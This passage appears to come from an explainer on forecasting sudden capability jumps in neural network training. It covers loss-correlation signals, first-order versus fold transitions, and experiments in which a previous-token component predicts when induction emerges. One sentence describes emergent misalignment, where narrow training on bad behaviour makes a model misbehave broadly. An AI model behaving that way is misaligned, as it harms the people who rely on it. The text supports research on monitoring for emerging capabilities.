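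This measure is more like the correlation between neighbouring patches of marsh, or between electrodes in a brain, than like autocorrelation. It also takes little compute, since it needs only the losses on the test examples.

The signal appeared early in four kinds of transition. Two were grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. The other two were the formation of components that continue repeated sequences, and stepwise learning in very simple networks. The researchers already knew where each transition was, so they could choose suitable test examples. Someone watching for an unknown skill would not know which examples to include.

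Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that Hennick and Corlouer report neither how much warning their signal gives at a fixed false-alarm rate nor how it compares with simpler methods. In Howe's own grokking experiments, a similar general-purpose signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but then raised false alarms in new runs. It had mostly been detecting the experimenter's changes to the training rather than the approaching transition.

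Even in theory, some abrupt transitions happen without any slowing beforehand. In a landscape with two valleys, for example, the system might move to the second valley as soon as it becomes the deeper one. The first valley can stay just as steep until the move, so recovery doesn't slow and fluctuations don't grow. Physicists call this a first-order transition. At a fold, by contrast, the system stays in its old valley until that valley disappears.

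Training may include transitions of both kinds. In the abrupt kind, the network has to find a narrow channel in the loss landscape, and the losses begin to move together once it does. This signal can appear before any visible gain in skill, but it shows that the change has started, not that the old state is losing stability.

A more basic difference is that a lake's state stays nearly still while outside conditions slowly change, whereas a network in training keeps changing to reduce its loss, even if its data stay the same. The formulas for recovery rate assume a system that fluctuates around a resting state, so applying them to a network in training is an analogy that needs its own experimental support.

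### Forecasting one skill from its parts

Howe got better results by watching for a known component of induction, the skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A network needs a component that looks back at the previous token before it can do this, so the appearance of that component could be a warning that induction will follow.

Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starts. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, and the component appeared a median of 975 steps earlier. The timing of its appearance predicted almost perfectly which models would learn first. A rule based on the overall loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

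Halving the learning rate more than doubled the lead, so the lead was not a fixed number of steps. Across 80 runs, the component appeared after about 84% of the steps needed to learn the skill. If it appears at step 5,000, the skill should therefore follow at around step 5,950, and the range Howe fixed before the final test would run from step 5,550 to step 6,800. All five new models in that test learned the skill within their predicted ranges.

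To measure how often an alarm would be false, Howe also trained models that could never learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. There were no false alarms at first. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the component appeared in all ten models that could not learn induction. Combining the component with an early sign of the skill in the model's output removed the false alarms.

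This is passive monitoring, but like the warning from falling photosynthetic efficiency before the cyanobacteria collapsed, it relies on knowing how one particular system works rather than on detecting critical slowing down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, likewise describes monitoring internal mechanisms as a way to notice a capability before it affects behaviour. Howe points out that for most capabilities that worry safety researchers, nobody has yet identified a component to monitor. Developers also train each of the largest models only once, without a matching version that can't learn the skill, so they couldn't directly measure the false-alarm rate.
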